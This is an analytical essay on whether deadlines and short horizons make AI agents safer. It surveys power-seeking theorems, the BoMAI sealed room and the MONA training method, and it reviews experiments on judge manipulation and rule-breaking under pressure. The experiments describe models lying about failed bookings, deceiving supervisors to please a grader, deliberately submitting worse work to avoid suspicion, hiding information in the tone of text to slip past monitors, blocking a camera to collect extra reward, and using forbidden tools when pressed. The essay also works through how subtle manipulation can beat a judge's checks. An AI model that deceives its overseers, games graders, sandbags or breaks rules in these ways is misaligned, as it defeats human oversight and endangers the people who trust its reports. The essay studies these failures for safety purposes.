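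Turner and colleagues define what agents "tend" to do by taking a reward function and shuffling which states get which rewards. An action tends to be optimal if it is best for at least as many of the shuffled versions as the alternative is.

The result depends on the discount factor, γ. Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on, and staying on leads, after one step, to a choice of two other final states. If γ is 1, only the final state matters. Shutdown and the other two final states are each equally likely to be the best, so staying on is best two times out of three. If staying on led to 999 final states instead of two, it would be best 999 times out of 1,000. But if γ is 0, the agent considers only the reward for its next state, so shutting down and staying on are equally likely to be best.

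Turner and colleagues prove that keeping options open tends to be optimal at every value of the discount factor γ, but only if the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, a condition they describe as hard to satisfy. Their more widely applicable results, including those about avoiding shutdown, are for γ = 1, where the agent maximises its average reward over an endless future. For example, if Pac-Man's rules stay the same but its scoring varies, most ways of scoring the game favour staying alive, because a dead player can reach only the "game over" screen. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

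This only weakly supports worries about an agent with a deadline. The shutdown results describe an agent with no deadline, and a short horizon is closer to the case where the tendency disappears. The theorems also concern optimal behaviour in finite, fully observable worlds, whereas real agents are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their situation.

### What the critics dispute

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects to Bostrom's reasoning that an agent will pursue power because power would help it reach its goals. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because other people and the law matter too. The argument for existential risk needs an even stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

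Thorstad argues that the theorems don't establish this. If agents avoid shutdown, that helps explain why an agent already trying to disempower people would be hard to stop, but not why it would be trying. We also learn little about any particular agent by shuffling rewards. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have become one. Training doesn't pick an agent's goals by shuffling either.

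In one objection, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most agents would tend to go there. Either that is true, and designers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sensible agent would treat the dream states as one because they are all much the same. In the second case, the number of states reveals little about what agents will do, and the original result about shutdown loses its force too.

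The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also asks what an agent with randomly selected desires would choose. According to Clark's summary, Gallow finds some bias towards keeping the same desires and towards choices that leave more options open later, but no reason to think the agent is more likely than not to promote its own survival. Thorstad also cites Gallow's point that getting rid of humans might leave an agent with fewer options, because there would be fewer others to interact with.

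Clark replies that the argument that an agent has an incentive to avoid interruption doesn't depend on counting goals. This argument works better for an agent with a narrow task, because its operators already know the task. If a broomstick has to fill a cauldron by 1 p.m. and somebody switches it off at noon with the cauldron half full, its score falls, regardless of how broomsticks with other goals might behave. Clark concedes that this shows only the direction of the incentive. Nobody can predict what the agent will do without knowing how strong the incentive is.

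An agent that gives enough weight to the payroll will leave the accounts department's machines alone, for the same reason that Thorstad doesn't rob banks. How far to trust such an agent therefore depends on how firmly its training has given it those other concerns. But Thorstad is arguing against a claim about permanent control over humanity, and a narrow agent can do serious harm with much less control. For example, silencing a critical alarm for an hour could be enough.

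### A sealed room

The most rigorous attempt to use a deadline to remove an agent's incentive to seek power is Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes putting the agent's computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is shut. If the operator presses the button to open it, the episode ends before the door moves, and the agent gets zero reward for all remaining steps. A time limit also prevents an episode from lasting forever.

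The agent maximises only its reward for the current episode. Because it works in a sealed room, it can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the episode is over. No outside plan can therefore increase its reward, however quickly the plan would work. In an ordinary office, an agent with a ten-hour deadline could still increase its reward through an outside plan that worked within ten hours.

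The agent also has to believe this, and it starts out without knowing how the world works. Suppose it is considering whether its reward is the number the operator types or the number that ends up in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both explanations fit the agent's experience perfectly. But under the second explanation, the agent might get more reward by tricking the operator into starting something outside that would later change the stored number.

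Cohen and colleagues deal with this by favouring world models that use little memory. Before seeing any evidence, the agent gives each model a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the amount of memory the model needs during an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is ½, ten extra units of memory reduce the weight about a thousandfold. A model that tracks the outside world during an episode should need more memory than one in which the outside stays frozen until the door opens, so the agent should come to prefer the second model.

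They call a model "benign" if the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events that the agent caused during the same episode. Their main safety theorem is

lim (β → 0) P(from some episode onwards, the agent always uses a benign model) = 1

With a severe enough memory penalty, designers can bring the probability that the agent eventually loses all interest in outside power as close to 1 as they like. Cohen and colleagues also prove that, in the long run, the agent earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes chooses its actions during training, so the design doesn't achieve safety by making the agent useless.

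The proofs assume that the agent's list of possible models includes a true description of the world, that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the true one. The evidence for the memory assumption is thin. Among programs that scored above the median on a public set of game-like tests, those for larger environments used more memory. The safety theorem also doesn't give a date by which the agent becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn early that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knows enough about the outside to make elaborate plans, but this part of the argument is informal. Nobody could run BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with a vast number of alternatives.

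Inside the room, the agent still has reason to seek any power available there, including influence over the operator. It gets less reward if the door opens early, so it gains by keeping the operator in the room. It also gets more reward for a convincing answer than for a correct one that the operator doubts. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this catastrophic, because if the agent has no goals outside the room, people can find its mistakes and try again. For example, a team could ask it in a later episode for the best argument against its earlier proposal.

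They take blackmail more seriously. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward. But it can act outside only through the operator, so the operator can defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing.

That defence works if the operator knows there is something to avoid. If the agent designs a medicine that looks excellent but has a fatal flaw, the operator may carry the design out of the room and give it to a manufacturer. The resulting deaths, like the illnesses from the dumped solvent, would come too late to lower the agent's score.

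An agent in a sealed room also can't do many of the jobs people want agents to do, such as booking travel or running an electricity grid. Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, accept that AI can do some simpler work usefully and safely, such as writing fairly basic code. But they argue that science on the scale of curing cancer needs long-running agents that work out for themselves how to reach a result. Researchers can do some of the work in parallel, but many steps depend on earlier discoveries, which can change the direction of the whole project.

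BoMAI could contribute to such a project over many episodes, with people carrying each answer out and bringing the next question in. If people needed a day to check each answer, a thousand answers would take nearly three years. An internet connection would save much of that time, but it would also let the agent carry out any outside plan that could raise its reward before the episode ends.

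## Manipulating the person who judges the work

An agent sealed in BoMAI's room can still influence the operator who types in its reward. Most agents outside such a room also have a judge, who may be a manager who signs off a report, a customer who leaves a rating, or another AI model that scores answers during training. The designers want good work, but a judge can only reward work that seems good, so the agent's score depends on what the judge believes when scoring the work.

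### When persuasion pays better than work

Suppose a city gives an agent ten hours to write a safety report on an old bridge, and an engineer scores the report at the deadline. Each hour the agent spends on real improvements, such as rechecking the load calculations, raises the score by 3 points. Each hour it spends on persuasion, such as smoothing the charts and moving awkward measurements to an appendix, raises the score by 5. If the agent spends w hours on real improvements and the rest on persuasion, its gain in points is

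3w + 5(10 − w) = 50 − 2w

The gain is highest when w is 0, so the agent spends all ten hours on persuasion. It gains 50 points instead of the 30 it would get from ten hours of real work, and the report is no more accurate than before. The agent chooses persuasion only because it raises the score more. If an hour of real work raised the score by 6 points, the agent would spend all ten hours on real work.

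The outcome is less extreme if persuasion has diminishing returns. Suppose the first hour adds 5 points and each further hour adds half a point less than the one before. The fifth hour then adds 3 points, the same as an hour of work on the report, so the agent spends four or five hours on persuasion and the rest on the report.

The agent's best choice also depends on how likely the judge is to notice manipulation. Suppose the engineer has a one in ten chance of noticing each hour's persuasion, and on noticing it takes off 20 points instead of adding 5. An hour of persuasion then earns 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5 points on average, which is less than honest work earns. But if the agent finds a subtler trick that the engineer notices only one time in twenty, the average rises to 3.75 points, and persuasion again earns more than honest work. Checking the work therefore discourages clumsy manipulation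 but can leave the agent with a reason to look for methods that are harder to notice.

Training can produce this sort of agent even if the judge is nearly always right. Holden Karnofsky's essay *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* compares two rules a model could learn from human ratings. The intended rule is to answer honestly, accurately and helpfully, and the unintended one is to work out what the judge will think is correct and say that. If a judge rates 1,000 answers and is mistaken about 20, answers that follow the intended rule get 980 good ratings, while those that follow the unintended rule get 1,000. Karnofsky concludes that in the long run this kind of training favours the unintended rule. But the 2% gap is small, and a model that learned the intended rule early might keep it for a long time, particularly if the judge's mistakes are hard to predict.

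### Why a short horizon does not help

An agent that cares only about what happens until its work is judged has no reason to want power afterwards, but it can still gain by influencing the judgment. It only has to keep the engineer persuaded until the score is final. A builder who hides bad wiring has to worry that the customer will find it later, but a later discovery won't change the agent's score. A tight schedule may even help the agent if it leaves the engineer less time to check.

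Short horizons rule out some slow methods of manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that a video recommender can't get a user addicted in one step, but might over many. The paper also suggests that clickbait and angry posts may spread on social media partly because of systems that look only one step ahead, since one misleading headline is enough to get a click. The evidence is ambiguous, because supply and demand could produce the same pattern.

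Shen and colleagues found that agents with hidden incentives produced measurable short-term shifts in users' beliefs during conversations about everyday advice. A short-term shift is enough to affect the verdict if the user judges the agent's work at the end of the conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) builds on their work and tests an interface for warning users about manipulation.

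### What counts as covert manipulation

Not all influence on a judge is objectionable. An agent that explains clearly why its answer is right also changes what the judge believes. Carroll and colleagues describe four features that a definition of manipulation might use:

- An *incentive* exists if influencing the person raises the system's reward in training.
- *Intent* exists if it makes sense to describe the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective. This says nothing about consciousness.
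- *Covertness* is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- *Harm* exists, on one account they discuss, if the person would have been better off without the action.

Manipulation is hard to define because each feature that might define it has problems. For example, people disagree about which changes in belief are harmful, and there is no agreed way to measure intent in a neural network. For an agent and its judge, a workable definition of covert manipulation is changing what someone believes or decides by means that the person does not notice and would object to.

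Suppose the bridge has a crack. The agent is using persuasion if it argues openly that the crack is harmless and shows its calculations, because the engineer knows what the agent is doing and can check the argument. Threatening to withhold the report until the engineer promises a high score would be coercion, because the engineer is fully aware of the pressure and does not consent to it. It would be covert manipulation if the agent worked out that the engineer stops reading at page 40 and reported the crack on page 90 for that reason.

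Every sentence in that report could be true. Carroll and colleagues treat deception, which aims to create a false belief, as a special case of manipulation, and give the example of someone who tries to keep you off a plane by telling you about real recent crashes. Hidden influence can also be welcome. Making organ donation the default on a form greatly increases the number of donors, partly through inertia, and many people would approve of it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) considers covertness a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires. The definition therefore also depends on whether the person would object.

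A model can learn to flatter without planning to. If the people rating a chatbot prefer answers that agree with them, training strengthens agreement, and the model may end up agreeing with everyone without having reasoned about the effects. One way to distinguish this habit from planning is to change the judge. If the new judge is an engineer known to hate flattery, a model with only the habit will keep flattering, while a model that plans around its judge will become blunt. Both models mislead the engineer, but the planning model is more dangerous because it can look for weaknesses in a judge it has never encountered.

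### Early experiments on misled judges

Developers train most chatbots partly by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the predicted rating becomes the reward. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes models better at their tasks or only better at winning approval. Some participants had three minutes to check each answer to a question about a long passage, and others had ten minutes to check each computer program. Other people, working without time limits, had already established which answers were right, and large sets of tests showed which programs were correct.

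After RLHF, the judges' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points in the three set-ups, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. In one question-answering set-up, judges approved 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65% after it. For wrong programs, the share approved rose from 30% to 48%. The trained models invented more convincing statistics and wrote tangled programs that passed the three to five tests a judge typically tried.

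These numbers are no longer good evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one experiment and reran it, they found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

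Micah Carroll, one of these critics, had already helped find manipulation in a different experiment. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes training a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, a user asks for help booking a ticket, but the booking system returns an error that the user can't see. Users tend to give a bad rating if the assistant mentions the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

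The booking conversations had only two turns, and other conversations had one. The lie works because the rating comes before the traveller gets to the airport. Williams and colleagues also tried training over up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour, which they attributed to unstable training.

In another setting, users asked for support in harmful behaviour, such as drug use, and only some of them rewarded the model for encouragement. Even when these made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from hints in their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations would probably see very little wrong.

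Williams and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour by using a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which was harder to detect. The watchful engineer could have the same effect on the bridge report by catching the crude trick but not the subtle one. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to change the harmful encouragement, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's results on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so anyone relying on those tests would have concluded that the model was getting safer.

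When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. It had learned to exploit a weakness without writing down a selfish plan, so a judge who checks the reasoning for signs of bad intent could miss the exploitation.

The users were all simulated. Williams and colleagues accept that some of the simulated feedback is unrealistic, but argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real people would reward a chatbot in similar ways. The experiment shows what happens when a chatbot is trained on feedback from judges with an exploitable weakness, but it can't show how common such judges are.

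### Whether current models work for the grader

More recent research also finds that ratings and misleading language can rise together. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a test about selling products, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims and *paltering*, which means using true statements to create a false impression. On political questions, these four kinds of language increased by about 4% to 10%. The experiment measured what the model wrote and not what it was trying to do, so this could all be unplanned, like flattery.

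Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for the planning. The difficulty is that a model trying to please its grader, meaning the automated process that scores its work, behaves exactly like a model trying to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. So researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about the grader. They wrote thousands of fake articles, memos and textbooks, and trained two copies of the same model on them. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other learned the reverse. If G is the grader, D is the developer and R is how often the model shows a behaviour f, the measurement is

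R(G wants f, D does not) − R(D wants f, G does not)

A large positive number means that the model follows the grader when the two disagree.

In the main honesty test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will never use a certain file-editing tool, and it can then finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. The researchers tested snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model taken during training, before any safety training. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early snapshot, the rates were closer, at 40% and 24%. In one example, the late snapshot recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure, decided that the grader would only run the tests, noted that it was about to deceive the supervisor, and then broke the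 promise.

The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could falsify figures in a regulatory report, and in tests of harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. During training, the snapshots increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference on quotation marks over that of users or leaders, though the increase was clearer on some tasks than others. There was little change when the conflict was only between users and leaders. The researchers also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained on coding tasks where it could cheat by editing the tests. On one question of style, its average shift towards the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

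This is good evidence that training can teach a model to aim for a favorable verdict on its work. The evidence comes from a single training run, though, and the snapshots had none of the safety training that OpenAI gives its released models. Højmark and colleagues also list short, simple tasks among the limitations because they are most worried about long projects, but short tasks are the relevant case for an agent with a narrow job and a deadline.

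The experiment shows a model deceiving a supervisor who had no say in its score, not manipulating its grader. The grader in the honesty test runs the code and can't be flattered. There is also some evidence of a model trying to influence what a judge believes. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which Claude Mythos Preview obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In about 5% of sampled training episodes for another model, Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader, though neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned one. Reading what a model writes about its motives will therefore miss some of these cases.

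The low figure of 9% is partly good news. The late snapshot nearly always kept its promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty, so a judge who can recognise and reward honest work can get a great deal of it. How such a model behaves where it expects the judge to see nothing is still an open question.

### MONA: rewarding foresight instead of results

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, for cases where the judge can't spot every trick. It limits what an agent can gain from any later step, whereas BoMAI limits what an agent can gain from events outside its room during an episode.

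Suppose the agent writing the bridge report spends its first hour drafting the checklist that the engineer will use to score the report. An easy checklist pays off nine hours later. Ordinary reinforcement learning counts that later reward, so it can teach the agent to write easy checklists, even if the engineer never understands what is going on. MONA removes the connection between the first hour and the last. At step i, the agent maximises only

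r_i^I + r_i^A

The first term is the immediate reward for that step. The second is the overseer's approval, which is a prediction of how useful the step will be for the rest of the job. The overseer has to make this prediction without seeing the outcome. An easy checklist then earns a reward only if the engineer reads it and thinks it is good.

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried MONA in three settings. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes a program, which is scored on those tests. Another model checks that the tests are correct, but not that they cover the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass, such as a set in which every test has the same right answer, so its bad programs got high scores. With MONA, the model got lower scores on its own tests, but its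 programs did better on high-quality tests that it had never been shown.

In another setting, a model summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the information in the tone of the summary, and the monitor noticed almost nothing. For a Welsh teacher whose application was marked for acceptance in the data, the model described the finances favourably, but for an English teacher with the same income and expenses, it wrote that the finances left very little to spare. With MONA, changing the nationality on the application made no difference to the decision.

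The remaining setting is a simple grid where an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole for 1 point. The game ends when a camera detects a box going into the hole. There are two boxes, so an agent that first blocks the camera with one of them can push both in and score twice. Each move subtracts only 0.01 points, so the second point is worth the extra moves. Agents that planned many steps ahead learned to block the camera. The MONA agent didn't, because blocking the camera earns no immediate reward and the overseer does not approve of it.

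#### The cost in performance

An agent trained with MONA learns only plans whose value its overseer can foresee. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played "Move 37" against the champion Lee Sedol, a move that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have rated it poorly, so Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would find such a move very difficult to learn, if it could learn it at all. They prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the overseer's foresight is perfect, and that with an expert's foresight it does at least as well as the expert. How much performance is lost with MONA therefore depends on how far the best plans go beyond what the overseer can foresee. In early 2025, they didn't recommend MONA for current systems because they thought better monitoring was enough.

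Letting the overseer see some results could improve its foresight, but it can also bring back the behavior MONA is meant to prevent. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan setting by having a fixed copy of the model complete each decision and basing the approval on how well the copy did. The trained model went back to hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries, since the fixed copy responded to the tone. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) starts from this problem. MONA's protection may weaken as the approval depends more on outcomes, until the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

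#### Deception in a single step

MONA is not designed to prevent deception that takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but does have an incentive to control the current approval. It can still gain by making the overseer think an action will turn out well. Giving a flattering answer takes only one step, as does writing a program that contains the expected test results instead of calculating them.

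If the agent wrote the bridge report in ten one-hour steps, MONA would stop it from writing an easy checklist in the first hour to score better in the tenth. But if the engineer still gave 5 points for an hour of persuasion and 3 for an hour of work, the agent would choose persuasion all ten times. If it handed in the whole report at once, the job would be one step and MONA would add nothing. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, and to combine MONA with methods that help overseers judge individual steps. This should help because single-step tricks are often easier to detect, but the judge still has to notice them.

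Another group has proposed reducing flattery by showing judges an answer's simulated consequences before they rate it. That should help against an assistant that lies about a booking, because the judge would see the traveller stranded at the airport. Farquhar and colleagues object that judging by consequences rewards the multi-step tricks that MONA is designed to prevent. Designers who worry about both problems have to decide which is more serious for the job.

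### From a misled judge to a catastrophe

Manipulation leads to catastrophe most directly when the agent hides a danger and the judge therefore approves something dangerous. Wanting a good score is enough motive for the agent to do this. The judge is often the last person who could catch incidental harm or a risky instrumental action, and manipulation removes that check. Manipulation also leaves few physical traces, so an impact penalty may miss it. The harm depends on what the judge is authorized to approve. A false report about a vaccine for a whole country could do far more harm than one about a single bridge.

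Researchers have demonstrated parts of this route separately. Williams and colleagues' model lied about bookings to get a better rating, and Højmark and colleagues' snapshots deceived a supervisor when they believed the grader would reward the result. These experiments used simulated users and small coding tasks, and none involved a judge approving something that could hurt people on a large scale. Researchers are unlikely to run one that does, because it would be too dangerous.

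Karnofsky describes a less direct route to catastrophe, in which training by trial and error rewards systems for misleading the people who rate them, and the systems end up with aims that nobody intended. If those aims are ambitious and the systems are powerful enough, they have reason to avoid being switched off and to take control from humans altogether. The argument assumes very capable AI, training methods like today's, and companies that keep pushing for more ambitious systems. It also assumes no specific countermeasures, because Karnofsky wanted to see what would happen by default. That last assumption is too pessimistic now that people are testing methods like MONA, though such methods only help if developers use them.

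For an agent with a narrow task, the weak point in this longer argument is the assumption that the agent's aim is ambitious. An agent that wants a high score from one engineer by tonight has an aim that nobody intended, but it has as little to gain from conquest as the factory agent with an order for one paperclip. The argument is stronger if training produces a more general aim, such as getting approval from every grader for as long as possible. Højmark and colleagues suggest that, in the extreme case, a model of this kind might try to take over the process that produces its reward, but their experiments didn't test this.

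The main reason for optimism is that people can learn from being fooled. A company that discovers a false booking can refund the traveller, change the ratings and retrain the model. Farquhar and colleagues thought in January 2025 that people could probably still detect and correct this kind of behaviour before it caused a catastrophe. They expected that to change as systems became more capable, especially if the systems could copy themselves. Correction also works only if people discover the deception in time to act, because a judge who has approved the release of a contagious organism can't undo the release a month later.

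## What current AI agents do under narrow instructions and deadlines

Researchers can test parts of this argument on existing agents. They give an agent a small job and a rule, make the job hard or impossible to finish without breaking the rule, and count how often the agent breaks it. These experiments show how agents behave when told to hurry, but not how an agent with a truly short horizon would behave. In 2026, agents on small jobs also damaged or broke into real computer systems.

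### PropensityBench: a forbidden tool and rising pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tested twelve language models on 979 invented jobs in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and "self-proliferation", which includes acquiring resources and copying oneself. Each job has one concrete goal and two tools that can supposedly achieve it, one safe and one dangerous. In one job, the dangerous tool lets the agent read a log file by forcibly gaining higher access rights. The agent's instructions forbid the dangerous tool by name and describe the harm it would do. Both tools are simulated, so using them has no real effect.

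The safe tool never works. Each time the agent uses it, it returns an error with a note that the fault lies in the system behind the tool. The agent can keep trying, give up, or use the forbidden tool. Using the forbidden tool ends the run, while giving up only brings the next message sooner. These messages press the agent to finish. The first arrives after up to 12 turns, and the agent gets up to 12 more turns after each one. There are 12 messages, each more intense than the last.

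The researchers ran every job under six kinds of pressure: time, money, scarce resources, threats to the agent, offers of more power, and hints that nobody is checking. In the time version, the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour. As it shrinks, the loss from delay also grows from under 5% of operations to over 95%, progress checks go from monthly to every second, and the pressure comes from a senior executive instead of an automated notice. An agent that gives in near the end could be responding to any of these changes.

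On average, the models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of jobs before any pressure message, and in 46.9% by the end of the last one. All six kinds of pressure raised the rate. The table shows half the models, and its last column is a calculation explained below.

| Model | Before any pressure | After all 12 messages | After all 12, with a harmless-sounding tool name | Most that repetition alone could produce |
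|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% | 38% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% | over 99% |

When the researchers asked whether the dangerous tool was allowed, the models answered no in more than 99% of cases, so ignorance of the rule doesn't explain why they used it. The reason they gave most often was that the job had to be finished. Using the tool was a means to finish a small task, and it didn't require an open-ended goal.

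Giving the tools harmless-sounding names raised the average rate across all twelve models from 46.9% to 64.2%, and almost quadrupled the rate for o4-mini. The researchers renamed `force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access` to `enable_direct_log_access_mode`, for example, without changing its function or the warnings about it. A model's knowledge of human norms may therefore depend partly on alarming words, and the commands that agents use in ordinary work often have dull names.

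#### How much of the rise comes from pressure

The rise from 18.6% to 46.9% is hard to interpret, because the first figure covers one round of turns and the second covers 13. Even if the messages had no effect, more rounds would give an agent more chances to use the forbidden tool. Suppose the chance in every round stays at h, the rate in the first round. The chance that the agent uses the tool at least once in 13 rounds is then

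1 − (1 − h)¹³

For GPT-4o, h is 4.7%, so the formula gives 46.5%, close to the measured rate of 46.1%. Sehwag and colleagues also report that GPT-4o's failures build up nearly linearly with each message, which is roughly what repetition alone would produce.

The formula gives an upper limit on the effect of repetition. If most of the risk lies in a few tempting jobs, the agent fails those early and later rounds add less. Eleven of the twelve models stay below their limits. Gemini 2.0 Flash far exceeds its own, so something about the later rounds must have made it more likely to use the forbidden tool.

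Pressure may still have affected the other eleven. More than 90% of GPT-4o's uses of the forbidden tool came right after a pressure message, even though it had up to 12 turns each time. But each message also followed another round of failure. Sending some agents 12 neutral reminders to continue would help separate the effect of pressure from the effect of being asked again.

The agents that used the forbidden tool did so early, at an average pressure level of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 12 (1.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro). The messages were still mild at that stage, so these agents didn't need an imminent deadline to break the rule. Repeated failures of the permitted tool were often enough.

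### When the rules block the task

In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) added strict rules to three existing tests for agents, which involve planning trips, using websites and calling software tools. They also wrote a medical scenario. They then made requests that the agent could satisfy most easily, or only, by breaking a rule.

In one example, a traveller has to reach Tokyo by 9 a.m. and the rules forbid air travel. The agent looks up trains, finds that the fastest arrives five hours late, and confirms after several more searches that no permitted route is quick enough. It then decides that getting the traveller there on time matters more than the rule, and books a flight "as an exception". When the researchers removed the urgent wording, the agent again found no permitted route that was quick enough, but it apologised and said so.

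Both versions of the request presumably included the deadline, since the dead end exists only because the traveller has to arrive by nine. They differed in how strongly they stressed it, so the comparison doesn't directly test the effect of having a deadline. It is also one illustrative case, so it doesn't show how often urgent wording changes the outcome.

The main experiment compared low and high pressure across all the tests. "Rules kept" is the average share of applicable rules that the agent obeyed at each step.

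| Model | Rules kept, low pressure | Rules kept, high pressure | Success, low pressure | Success, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% |

All five models followed fewer rules under high pressure. Jiang and Tang argue that capable agents deliberately trade safety for success, and GPT-4o fits that description because its success rate rose as it broke more rules. Llama-3-70B shows the same pattern, but only slightly. The other three models broke more rules and also succeeded less often, which looks more like an agent struggling with a harder task. On impossible tasks, the success measure counts a well-explained refusal as a success, so a higher score could partly come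 from better refusals.

Simple remedies didn't help GPT-4o. Under high pressure it kept 54.5% of the rules with no remedy, 51.1% when its instructions repeated the rules prominently, and 52.9% when it had to criticise its own plan first. Another remedy, "pressure isolation", hides the urgent messages and failed attempts from the part of the system that makes the plan. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 46.8% to 55.8%, but GPT-4o's only to 56.1%. Hiding the pressure therefore left most of GPT-4o's decline in place, which suggests that the conflict between the request and the rules mattered more than the urgency.

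A preliminary experiment that used no urgent wording gives some support for assigning agents shorter tasks, which leave them less opportunity to lose track of what the user asked for. The researchers lengthened trip-planning tasks from the usual 10 to 20 steps to more than 50, and in another version they made the tools fail at random. Both changes made agents break more rules. The agents were worse at meeting requirements the user had stated, such as a budget, than at meeting common-sense ones.

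#### A model of pressure

Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *Agentic Pressure*, report the same table of results, so their paper isn't a second, independent piece of evidence. It adds a mathematical model of why an agent might break a rule as time runs out. Pressure at time t is

P_t = σ((W_t / r_t) × M)

Here W_t is the work still needed, r_t is the time or other resources left, and M is a multiplier for the user's urgency. The function σ describes how sensitive a particular model is to pressure. The agent picks the action a with the lowest value of

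P_t × F(a) + c × V(a)

F(a) is the agent's estimate of the chance that the action fails to achieve the goal. V(a) is 1 if the action breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, and c is a fixed penalty for breaking one. It follows that the agent breaks a rule when

P_t × (F_keep − F_break) > c

where F_keep and F_break are the chances of failure if it keeps the rule and if it breaks it. In the Tokyo case, keeping the rule is certain to fail, so F_keep is 1. If a flight has a 10% chance of arriving late, F_break is 0.1, and the agent books the flight once P_t is above about 1.1c. If a permitted train would do just as well as the flight, the left side is zero and no amount of pressure makes the agent break the rule.

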